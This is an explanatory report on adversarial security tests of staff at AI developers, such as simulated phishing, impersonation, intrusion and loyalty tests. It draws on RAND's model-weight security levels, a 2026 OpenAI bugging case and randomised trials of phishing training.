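# Do Adversarial Tests of Staff at AI Companies Build or Erode Security Culture?

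## What are adversarial tests of staff, and what is security culture?

An adversarial test of staff is an authorised, deceptive exercise in which an organisation plays the attacker against its own people. The usual example is a fake phishing email, but a test can also be a phone call, a visitor without a badge, or a covert check on whether an employee would steal or leak. Most of these tests imitate social engineering, which means deceiving people, rather than breaking software, to gain access or information. AI developers have a particular reason to run them, because spies and criminals want their model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

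Suppose an engineer at an AI company, whose account can reach the model weights, clicks a bad link at 6 pm and types her password into the page that opens. A minute later, something about the page bothers her. If she calls the security team now, they can shut off her login before anyone uses it. If she says nothing, an intruder may have the whole night. Her choice depends partly on what happened after her last adversarial test, perhaps a short explanation or perhaps an email to her manager. According to *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, staff who fear reprisals report mistakes late or not at all. Security specialists disagree about whether adversarial tests make staff more likely to report mistakes, and almost all the experimental evidence comes from hospitals, ministries and ordinary firms, not AI developers.

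### How the tests work

Simulated phishing means fake malicious messages that an organisation sends its own staff to test or train them. The security team chooses the recipients, the date and the lure, which is the story a deceptive message or call uses to get someone to act, such as an expiring password or an unpaid invoice. An outside firm often sends the messages. Hielscher and Parkin (2024) interviewed 15 security awareness managers from large European organisations for *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team*. Thirteen of the managers worked with vendors, and one described a paid campaign that failed because the company's own defences blocked the emails.

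The vendor's platform logs what each recipient does. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses such logs from a large research university that ran 17 rounds of simulated phishing on a total of 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. The click rate, the share of recipients who fall for a message, was 12.47%, and the report rate, the share who tell the security team about it, was 5.62%. For some rounds the logs also show who opened the email and who went on to enter a password. Anyone who clicked was taken immediately to a training page, a method called embedded training.

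Only the security team and the vendor need to know the date of a test, though staff may know that tests happen. In *Genuine email phishing scam or IT phishing simulation?*, a notice to staff at Milton Keynes University Hospital in England, the IT department explains that it runs simulations "from time to time" and that 21% of staff fell for the latest one. Results with names attached may go to managers. In a survey of awareness professionals by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, 63% said their organisations inform the line manager about risky behaviour by staff, and 15% said they name and shame.

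In an impersonation test, the tester phones an employee or sends them a chat message, posing as the IT help desk or a colleague locked out of an account, and asks for a login code or remote control of the employee's laptop. Criminals do the same. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as summarised by the training vendor NINJIO, describes attackers who pose as help-desk staff in Microsoft Teams chats and then work from the victim's own machine. Verizon's researchers had trouble finding organisations that run voice or text tests, so there is little evidence on these tests.

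A phone test can't be scored by counting clicks. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, which draws on a vendor's data, proposes measuring how far the conversation got before the person verified the caller. The tester keeps notes and perhaps an audio recording. Normally, only the tester, the person who authorised the test and somebody who can call it off know about it beforehand. The written report can leave out the target's name, but the tester has still listened to a colleague being fooled, which is more personal than reading a line in a log.

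In a physical intrusion test, a tester enters the building. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes such tests in *Physical Penetration Testing* as including phishing emails, phone calls and tailgating, in which the tester follows an employee through a controlled door. One of the managers whom Hielscher and Parkin interviewed leaves flash drives around the offices and checks whether people have locked their screens. The executives who commission an intrusion test know about it, while guards and receptionists generally don't. The executives receive photographs, door logs and the tester's notes, which may well identify whoever held the door. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues caution in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* that a careless test can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation.

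A loyalty test is a covert test of whether an employee will steal, leak or accept an improper approach. It targets insider threat, which is harm by someone with authorised access, whether deliberate, coerced or accidental (the engineer at 6 pm is an accidental case). A company might plant a decoy file, named to suggest unreleased model weights, in a folder that an employee can reach but has no reason to open, and set an alarm for anyone who copies it. Or someone working for the company might pose as a rival's recruiter and ask for something confidential as proof of experience. Very few people would know beforehand, perhaps an investigator, a lawyer and one executive. The results identify the employee and what they did, and go to people who can dismiss them or call the police. Companies can also use decoys without suspecting staff, to detect outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.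 A decoy is a loyalty test when the company plants it to tempt its own staff.

### What a test is for

Companies run these exercises to measure the organisation, to train people, or to find individuals to take action against. CREST lists similar uses for simulated phishing. These purposes call for quite different tests, but the phishing platform doesn't separate them, because the same log can be used for all three.

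A company can measure how vulnerable its staff are to phishing without naming individuals, but it needs fair samples and test emails of consistent difficulty. *Don't take the bait* (2017), a short guide from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), advises organisations to decide what they want to learn before writing the email. For instance, to learn whether new recruits are more vulnerable than longer-serving staff, a company sends the same message over the same period to groups of equal size that differ only in length of service. It also avoids mailing too many people who sit near each other, since they will react to one another as well as to the email.

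*Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* argues that a test should expose an unknown risk and lead to useful repairs, and that deceiving staff seldom does either. That seems right for a mass phishing email, since the company could have guessed that somebody would click. The argument is less convincing for a phone test that reveals a help desk resetting passwords without checking who is calling, because the company can fix that the same week.

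Training needs immediate feedback, so the person who clicks has to learn at once that the message was a test. This makes the training's effect harder to measure. Hydari and colleagues note that clicking triggers the training, so the people who receive it have already shown themselves susceptible. A simple comparison of trained and untrained staff therefore gives little evidence of whether the training worked.

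A test meant to identify staff for disciplinary action must be kept secret, record names and produce evidence that would stand up in a hearing. The NCSC warns that punishing people for clicking on emails their own company sent "starts to resemble entrapment", and tells organisations to check with their HR department before running any simulation.

In practice, these purposes overlap. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reproduces the emails that one company's information security team sent to employees who clicked in a phishing test. The emails said the system had determined that "you performed a dangerous action", and employees who did it repeatedly faced mandatory training. The security team may regard this as education, but an employee could easily take it as a warning followed by a penalty. Some companies test mainly because they have to. One manager told Hielscher and Parkin about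 trying to keep phishing tests to a minimum, but also cited a banking regulator's review that said, "You have to phish."

### Security culture and its measures

Security culture is the shared habits and expectations that decide how staff act on security when nobody is checking. *Developing a cyber security culture* (2021), a review of 58 studies, found no universally agreed definition. *Security Culture* (2020), from CPNI, the British agency that then advised on protective security, defined it as a set of values that everyone in an organisation shares. NCSC's *Cyber security culture principles* (June 2025) defines it as a shared sense, among people in a workplace, of what is normal and what matters in cyber security, and adds that it influences people's capacity for trust and learning. The Government Security Group's *Improving security culture*, guidance for the British civil service, treats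 people's behaviour as a direct consequence of how well security works for them and of the wider culture around them. If culture is a set of values in employees' heads, a test can measure it without changing it. On the Government Security Group's definition, a test is also one of the causes of the culture, because being tested is part of how staff experience security.

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure security culture. NPSA's *What is the Security Culture Tool?* describes a set of three: one asks how often people carry out security behaviours, another how well they understand the threats and their own responsibilities, and the last how well they think the organisation manages security. Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, uses the tool within its insider threat programme. Surveys can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether the engineer expects trouble if she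 owns up. But Government Security Group finds that surveys often bring low return rates and poor data, and *Developing a cyber security culture* adds that they capture a single moment, suffer from self-report bias, and tend to measure what people know about policy rather than what they do. A survey about adversarial tests may also miss the harm it was meant to find, because people who have come to distrust the security team have the least reason to answer candidly.

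Many managers look at the click rate, which 88% of the organisations in the CREST survey measured. The rate depends heavily on the lure. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that, among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, 7.0% clicked on easy test emails and 15.0% on hard ones. An NCSC researcher quoted in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* said, "You can get any result you want by adjusting the emails you send out". The US standards agency NIST has published a scale for rating the difficulty of test emails, partly because a low click rate on an easy one can create a false sense of security.

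The report rate is a closer measure of culture, since nobody reports by accident, but it also depends on a company's mix of jobs and on habit. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study, employees who frequently used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, against 7.6% for those with specialised computer use. In the university logs, people who had reported one test email reported the next 43% of the time, and everyone else 4% of the time, so a rising report rate could mean that a small group of regular reporters has grown a little. Raw incident counts are even more ambiguous. In *From Compliance to Impact* (2023), the security awareness team at a US government agency took increased reporting as a sign of success, but more reports can also mean more attacks.

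The most telling figure for the engineer at 6 pm is the self-report rate, which is the share of people who told the security team among those whom system logs show fell for a message. Suppose a company sends a lure to 1,000 people, and 120 click and 60 report, roughly the same proportions as at the university. If all 60 reports come from people who spotted the fake, the self-report rate is 0 out of 120. If 40 of them come from people who clicked and then had second thoughts, it is 40 out of 120, or 33%. The click rate is 12% and the report rate 6% in both cases, but the security team would have much hope of hearing from the engineer only in the second. Platforms already hold the data for this calculation. Hydari and colleagues recorded clicking and reporting separately, because an employee can click a message and report it later.

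The self-report rate is easy to get wrong, however. Embedded training tells people immediately that the message was a test, so they have nothing left to report. A company that wants an accurate rate has to delay the reveal for a few hours. People who never notice their mistake can't report it either, so a low rate may mean that the lure was convincing, not that staff were afraid to report. Small samples are a particular problem at AI developers. If 50 people have access to the model weights and 12% of them click, only six people could report, and each one's decision moves the self-report rate by 17 percentage points. Such a company would have to pool several tests before drawing conclusions.

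### Three kinds of report

*Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations* (Ertan, Crossland and colleagues, 2018) lists, as part of an effective security culture, that people report when things look suspicious or go wrong and feel comfortable doing so. Telling the security team about a stranger's email is very easy for an employee, and phishing tests give staff plenty of practice at it. It is harder to admit one's own mistake, report a colleague's suspicious conduct, or point out a weakness in the company's defences.

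Reporting one's own mistake is hard because it may lead to punishment. A just culture policy tries to remove that obstacle by letting staff report honest errors without punishment, while still imposing sanctions for reckless or malicious acts. Employees who notice a colleague's suspicious conduct may fear being wrong about a friend, or the friend finding out that they reported it. Loyalty tests could complicate this, because staff who know that their company uses fake recruiters may wonder whether a colleague's odd request is another test, and either ignore it or report everything. Reporting a weakness in the company's defences, such as a folder that exposes model weights to people who don't need them, puts nobody under suspicion, but it criticises somebody's work and may delay a project. An employee who found the weakness by breaking a rule also has to admit that.

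A test can encourage one of these and suppress another, so a high report rate for phishing emails is weak evidence about any of the three. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a pilot study of security culture at a safety-critical industrial organisation, shows how much phishing reporting can differ from other reporting. Most interviewees said they would feel safe reporting a security incident, especially phishing, and knew about the Microsoft Outlook button for reporting it. But most were also unsure how to report anything else, or what was worth reporting, and had never reported an incident except with that button.

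## Which insider and social-engineering threats do AI developers face, and how do they respond?

An outsider who wants a model's weights can break into the computers that store them or work through somebody who already has access. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, examined both routes in a report on securing model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Five of these depend on recruiting or pressuring people: bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, exerting leverage over the whole organisation, and exploiting access that the organisation has approved. RAND groups social engineering separately, with other ways of getting somebody's login.

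### Why staff with access to weights are targets

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a trained model. A thief avoids the training cost and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

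The weights of a leading model are harder to steal than a design idea, which an engineer can memorize. They take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and may trigger an alarm. Anyone whose job already involves moving weights is therefore especially useful to an attacker, because heavy traffic on that person's account looks normal.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. RAND's benchmark for a company that wants to withstand insiders allows 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run code on them through an interface that limits how much data comes out. A spy needs only one of these people, so shortening the list gives spies fewer people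 to try, but it also shrinks the already small samples in the company's own tests.

Spies usually build a relationship before asking for secrets. A former FBI agent quoted in 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, said that an approach begins with conferences, business introductions, drinks or even dating apps, and develops gradually. Others try to get hired. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing to the US securities regulator before it listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure staff after they join.

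An attacker can learn a lot about staff before contacting any of them. In 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into software that Anthropic buys from other companies for personnel, customer records and IT. According to 虎嗅网, the agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting notes, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that the intrusion affected a limited set of systems and did not reach model weights or source code. But salaries and meeting notes would help an attacker write a convincing lure or choose whom to bribe.

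It is hard to say how common these threats are. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they differed widely on how feasible bribery and similar methods are, and only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The small number of known cases is therefore not very reassuring, but this secrecy also means that outsiders mostly have to rely on the experts' estimates of the problem's size.

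### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop. It also lists measures for each level, and a company at one level should also have the measures for all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that involve staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
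| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | Phishing drills; blameless reporting of lost devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Insider-threat programme; attack exercises with employee credentials; tests of physical security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Stricter insider-threat programme; occasional integrity tests |
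| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

RAND introduces phishing tests early, at SL2, where it wants the security team to send fake attacks "to identify and educate employees who are not compliant". Such a drill both trains employees and singles some out, and RAND doesn't say what should happen to those it identifies. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore run excellent phishing drills and still have no defence against a dishonest employee.

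At SL3, a company checks the background of every employee, and repeats an extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Staff know that the company monitors what they do with the weights, which RAND hopes will deter some of them. They also learn how to recognise an approach and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. RAND would also prefer the security team to stage attacks to see whether employees report them, which seems more useful than testing who clicks.

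SL3 also includes red-teaming, in which skilled outsiders attack the company as a real intruder would. RAND wants the company to give this team an employee's credentials, to find out how much damage a dishonest employee could do. This tests the insider threat without deceiving or tempting real employees, or giving them reason to feel accused. Similarly, RAND's example of a decoy is a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has access to, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. Many of the experts thought decoys were ineffective.

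Several of RAND's measures limit the harm from an employee's mistake. From SL2, anyone who touches the weights must log in with a physical security key as well as a password, so an intruder who phishes a password can't reach the weights with it alone. At SL3, RAND wants software to enforce security rules wherever possible, for example by disabling links in emails from outside the organisation. An ordinary phishing test would then have little to measure. At SL4, at least 24 hours must pass before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' laptops can't propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

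RAND's advice on blame is mixed. At SL2, it should be "very easy and blameless" to report a lost or stolen device. At SL3, the company may tell staff that it will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files or systems, including tampering through negligence. The two policies are probably compatible, but an employee who has just done something careless on a sensitive system may still decide to keep quiet.

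RAND built the levels from expert judgement and public evidence about past attacks, and ran no experiments on which measures work. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but agreed less at higher levels. At SL4 and SL5, they argued most about measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The report does not estimate how large the harm to culture would be.

### The recording device at OpenAI

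On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story that draws on the criminal complaint, reports that somebody had covered the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. Cross (2026), in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*, writes that OpenAI's counter-surveillance team found it during a routine sweep. That is plausible but weakly sourced, since the same article also credits OpenAI's AI models with finding the device. OpenAI's own statement mentions the models only as tools it used afterward to understand the device and work out where it had come from.

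OpenAI concluded that an employee had planted the recorder in the conference room a few days earlier, and reported the matter to the FBI. The room had no camera at the time, but other office cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, near it about six times in September. He was not authorized to enter the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, and the following week it filmed him going in and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he had also used a workplace productivity tool to ask repeatedly about the company's addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Before his arrest, he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that investigators also accuse him of using his wife's account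 with an AI chatbot to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

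The complaint doesn't explain what he would have done with any recordings, and it is disputed whether a government was involved. In October, prosecutors persuaded Judge Alex Tse to hold him without bail as a flight risk. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that they cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. They also cited one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, which they said the Saudi government had paid for. After the arrest, his wife and infant son left the country on tickets that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought. His lawyer replied that the official was related to the wife by marriage and that she had left because of a visa problem.

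On 24 November the same judge released him on $1 million bail, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the defence had no grounds to assume their investigation was over. The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

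### What a test could have revealed

A phishing test would have given OpenAI no useful information about this threat. Whoever planted the recorder needed to get into a room, which didn't depend on deceiving anyone by email. An employee who intends to bug an executive meeting can pass every phishing test and promptly report every message, so the results are not evidence of loyalty or disloyalty.

Phishing does matter for a related risk. If an engineer could look up meeting rooms and calendars with an ordinary workplace tool, an outsider with a stolen login could presumably do the same and learn when and where executives meet. A phishing or help-desk test could show how easily an outsider might get such a login.

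A physical intrusion test would have come much closer to the case. A tester with an ordinary employee's badge could try to enter the executive rooms and plug a harmless device into a television. The company would learn whether the doors stop people who lack permission and how long the device stays in place. RAND includes physical tests and sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3, and suggests sweeping about once a month. With monthly sweeps, a device planted at a random time would stay undetected for about 15 days on average. Prosecutors date the planting to around 28 September, so OpenAI found the device after roughly two days. That is fast, but a routine sweep that happened to fall in the right week could have found it just as quickly. A walk around the office would have shown that the room had no camera, without any need to deceive staff.

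The least known part of the story is whether any colleagues reported concerns. ABC News credits cameras and the company's analysis of the device, and mentions no colleague who raised a concern. Perhaps nobody saw anything odd, since an engineer standing in a corridor is not very suspicious and few people know which rooms their colleagues may enter. A company could test whether staff report suspicious behavior by having someone unfamiliar hang around a restricted area and counting the reports, but this would measure alertness to strangers, which is easier than suspecting a workmate.

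Prosecutors haven't established the culprit's motive, so it's unclear whether a loyalty test would have caught them. Someone already working for a government might ignore a fake recruiter, as might someone acting out of curiosity or a grudge.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. In the OpenAI case, the rule was already strict enough, because the engineer had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI lacked a way to enforce the rule or to notice when somebody broke it.

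### How the companies have responded

AI developers were hiring people to look for insiders before the recorder turned up. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. According to a Financial Times investigation relayed by Constantin, OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies to look for risks among its employees. Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council in 2025, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. This fits RAND's advice to have at least one person with hands-on experience of state-level attackers on the security team at SL3, and at least ten at SL4.

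虎嗅网 reports that Revelio Labs, a company that analyses recruitment data, counted 33 recruitments for insider-risk work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9 in 2025. The article's summary dates Anthropic's earliest figure to 2023, however, and it isn't clear whether Revelio counted adverts or people hired. The counts also come without staff totals, so insider-risk work may not have grown faster than the companies themselves. But the counts more than doubled at both companies in a single year, which probably reflects a real change.

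OpenAI has advertised for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of about $230,000 to $500,000. An earlier advert, in early 2024, was for an internal risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. The senior investigator looks for threats before they cause an incident, using system logs, access records and interviews, and works with the personnel, legal and IT departments and, if necessary, the police. Anthropic has advertised for an internal risk investigator to follow up alerts from monitoring software, assess whether outsiders are targeting employees, and conduct "sensitive interviews" with staff. The senior OpenAI job and the Anthropic job are both about investigating people, and 虎嗅网 lists no phishing tests or training among their duties.

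Staff may well hesitate to report their mistakes to security if the team that resets their logins also interviews suspected leakers, even if the last phishing test was friendly. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the two jobs separate and telling staff that it has done so.

Companies have also changed their offices. According to the Financial Times, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, OpenAI closes off areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park, which other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers could well have stopped an employee from reaching an executive conference room, or at least have left a record of the attempt. They also damage goodwill less than covert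 tests do, because turnstiles are visible and apply to everyone equally.

Vetting and monitoring reach further into people's lives. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Its *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) covers how it handles personal information about American staff and applicants. The chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, recommends that firms with national security work check candidates' finances, social contacts and social media, use lie detectors if necessary, and repeat the financial checks after hiring. A recruiter of security executives complained in the same article that security teams have no veto and that executives do whatever they like. RAND wants the security team to have a veto at SL4, including over network and workplace decisions. Staff have good reason to resent checks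 that their bosses can refuse.

Employees have also pushed for better security. Some OpenAI staff were raising concerns internally before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

### What developers publish about testing their staff

Developers publish very little about testing their staff. In 2024, RAND reviewed the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which match precautions to how dangerous a model is. It concluded that these frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. In 2026, when the Financial Times asked about espionage, OpenAI replied that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Neither OpenAI nor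 Anthropic said in its reply whether it sends employees fake phishing messages, phones them under false pretences, or tests their loyalty.

No AI developer appears to have published click, report or self-report rates for its own staff, or explained what happens to people who fail a test. Some secrecy is reasonable, because knowing the dates and lures of future tests, or the location of decoys, would help an attacker. Last year's overall click rate would help much less, since any competent attacker already assumes that some employees will click. The policy for people who fail is even safer to publish, because it works only if staff know it.

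Public evidence about AI companies is therefore limited to one unresolved prosecution, a few job adverts, and anonymous accounts of office layouts. It shows that developers take insider threats seriously and have moved towards investigation and physical barriers, but not whether their tests work or how they affect the staff who take them.

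## Do phishing tests make an organisation harder to breach?

The best evidence on phishing tests comes from trials outside the AI industry, at employers including a ministry, a hospital system and a financial technology firm. These trials suggest that the tests and the training attached to them reduce clicking a little at best. That isn't enough to keep out an attacker who writes to a hundred people. The evidence that staff reports help a company catch attacks is stronger, but people also report suspicious emails at organisations that don't train them to.

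### What the trials found

Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, found the largest benefit of any randomised trial. They divided 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs into four groups. One group received three emails with infographics about phishing, another received a fake phishing email and a note the same day explaining that it was fake, a third received both, and a control group received neither. Forty days after the fake email, in December 2015, all four groups got a message that claimed to come from the IT department and asked them to log in to raise their mailbox limit. About a third of the control group clicked, and 22% entered a password. The share who entered a password was 16% in the infographics group, 14% in the group that had received the earlier fake, and 13% in the group that had received both, so adding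 infographics to the fake email made almost no difference.

That is a large effect for one email, but the researchers measured it only once, with a message that closely resembled the first. They also couldn't rule out that staff had simply realised their employer could see who gave away a password. However, somebody in one division posted a notice that the first email was fake, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was because the control group there could read it too.

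Most companies that run phishing tests run them regularly and use embedded training, which shows a training page to employees who fall for a fake email. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Daniele Lain and two colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, tested this training at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees, half of whom received the training. That half did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the others, and entered a password or let an attached file run code 2,730 times, against 2,155.

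As a share of all the emails sent, these dangerous actions rose from about 3.7% to 4.6%, so the harm was small. The researchers suspect that the training page gave people false confidence. In a survey afterwards, 43% of the people who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some of them may have mistaken the page for a security system that had stopped a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 people surveyed gave complete answers, so this explanation is tentative. The training was also voluntary, and the company didn't check whether anyone read it.

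The same trial tested warning banners, which cut clicks by about two-thirds, more than training achieved in any of the randomised trials. Employees who saw no banner clicked 3,964 times. In equally large groups, those who saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, and those whose banner listed the reasons clicked 1,289 times. The benefit against real attacks would probably be smaller, because only the fake emails carried banners and staff may have learned that a banner meant a test.

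*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. People in the control group saw only an error page after clicking. Four other groups saw training pages, either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had fooled them. On average, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

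The lure affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Trained and untrained staff clicked on the vacation email at almost the same rate. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. The hospital also requires an annual online security course, and staff who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year before.

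Training people before the test doesn't seem to work much better. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, some employees watched lectures about phishing, others watched the lectures and then practised on sample emails, and a control group had no training. Each person then received one fake email within three months. Neither course significantly changed how many people clicked or reported. The firm had to train most employees to meet regulations, so the control group was small and the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

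If training pages do help, the benefit may come more from the reminder than from the lesson. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain and four colleagues sent three fake emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. Staff who saw a training page after a mistake did better on later emails than a control group, although few of them read the page. Staff who instead received an email warning of consequences did at least as well. Compulsory training for the people most likely to click did not significantly improve their results, and rewards for reporting had no visible benefit.

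Sending people to the training page a day later worked about as well as sending them immediately. That is useful for a company that wants to measure its self-report rate, because it has to wait before revealing the test. But six weeks is too short to show how long a reminder lasts.

### Why the results disagree

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They followed just over 1,300 employees at the 20 companies of a European group through 2024. Each employee received up to ten fake emails, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months. The researchers credit the training for this fall and present compulsory courses as what earlier trials of voluntary ones lacked.

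However, there was no untrained group for comparison, and the emails changed from month to month. The share of people fooled ranged from zero to 36% across the 31 templates. A few hard emails in January or easy ones in autumn could have produced much of the decline, even if nobody had learned anything.

Comparing click rates over time can be misleading. In the Dutch trial, about 15% of people in the groups that received two fake emails clicked on the first, and more than 20% clicked on the second. The second email was probably just harder to spot, since about a third of the control group clicked on it. Without the control group, the test would have seemed to make people more likely to click.

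Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. Chance alone could produce this result, so it doesn't show that people learned. If every employee received ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of falling for each one (the study's average), and never learned, about 41% would fall for at least one email, and 78% of those would fall for exactly one.

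One of their findings may matter to AI developers that are hiring quickly. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the people fooled. Perhaps longer-serving employees had benefited from training, or perhaps newcomers don't yet know what a normal email from their employer looks like.

A more basic problem is that embedded training reaches only people who click. In a typical round at the hospital, about 10% of staff clicked and the rest received no training, although many of them would click later. More than half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed the training in only 24% of visits. Volunteers in one of the laboratory studies that found larger benefits spent 15 minutes on the training. The Dutch ministry sent its explanatory note to everyone who had received the fake email, which may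 partly explain its better result.

Lasting differences between people also distort the figures. Suppose that one employee in ten clicks half the time, everyone else clicks 5% of the time, and nobody ever changes. The people who clicked on the last test will click on the next one 29% of the time, and the people who didn't will click 7% of the time. The gap exists only because more of the frequent clickers are in the first group, but a security manager could easily conclude that clicking is a habit or that the training page makes people worse.

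Hydari and colleagues found this pattern in the university logs, where people who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. After adjusting for differences in people's jobs, past behaviour and general tendency to click, they estimate that clicking and seeing the training page together raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the estimate was 11.6 points. Their main conclusion, that most repeat clicking reflects differences between people, fits the 1.4-point estimate much better than the 7.1-point one.

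In the logs, clicking on one test email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 11.1 percentage points when both used the same persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 4.1 points when they shared none. A company that reuses similar lures will therefore see more repeat clickers than one that varies them.

The content of the training page may matter too. At the hospital, staff who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than staff who had opened one without finishing it. Each additional static page completed was associated with an 18.5% higher likelihood of clicking. These figures are weak evidence about the pages themselves, because staff chose whether to finish them and could complete several only by clicking several times.

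At the university, clicking in one test had almost no effect on whether people clicked in the next if the training page explained the emotional trick and urged them to report. But those explanations appeared only with emails that played on curiosity, so the type of email may explain some of the difference. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page were slightly more likely to click next time than people who closed it within ten seconds. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is harmless. The university's security team wanted stiffer penalties for repeat clickers, but the study didn't test any.

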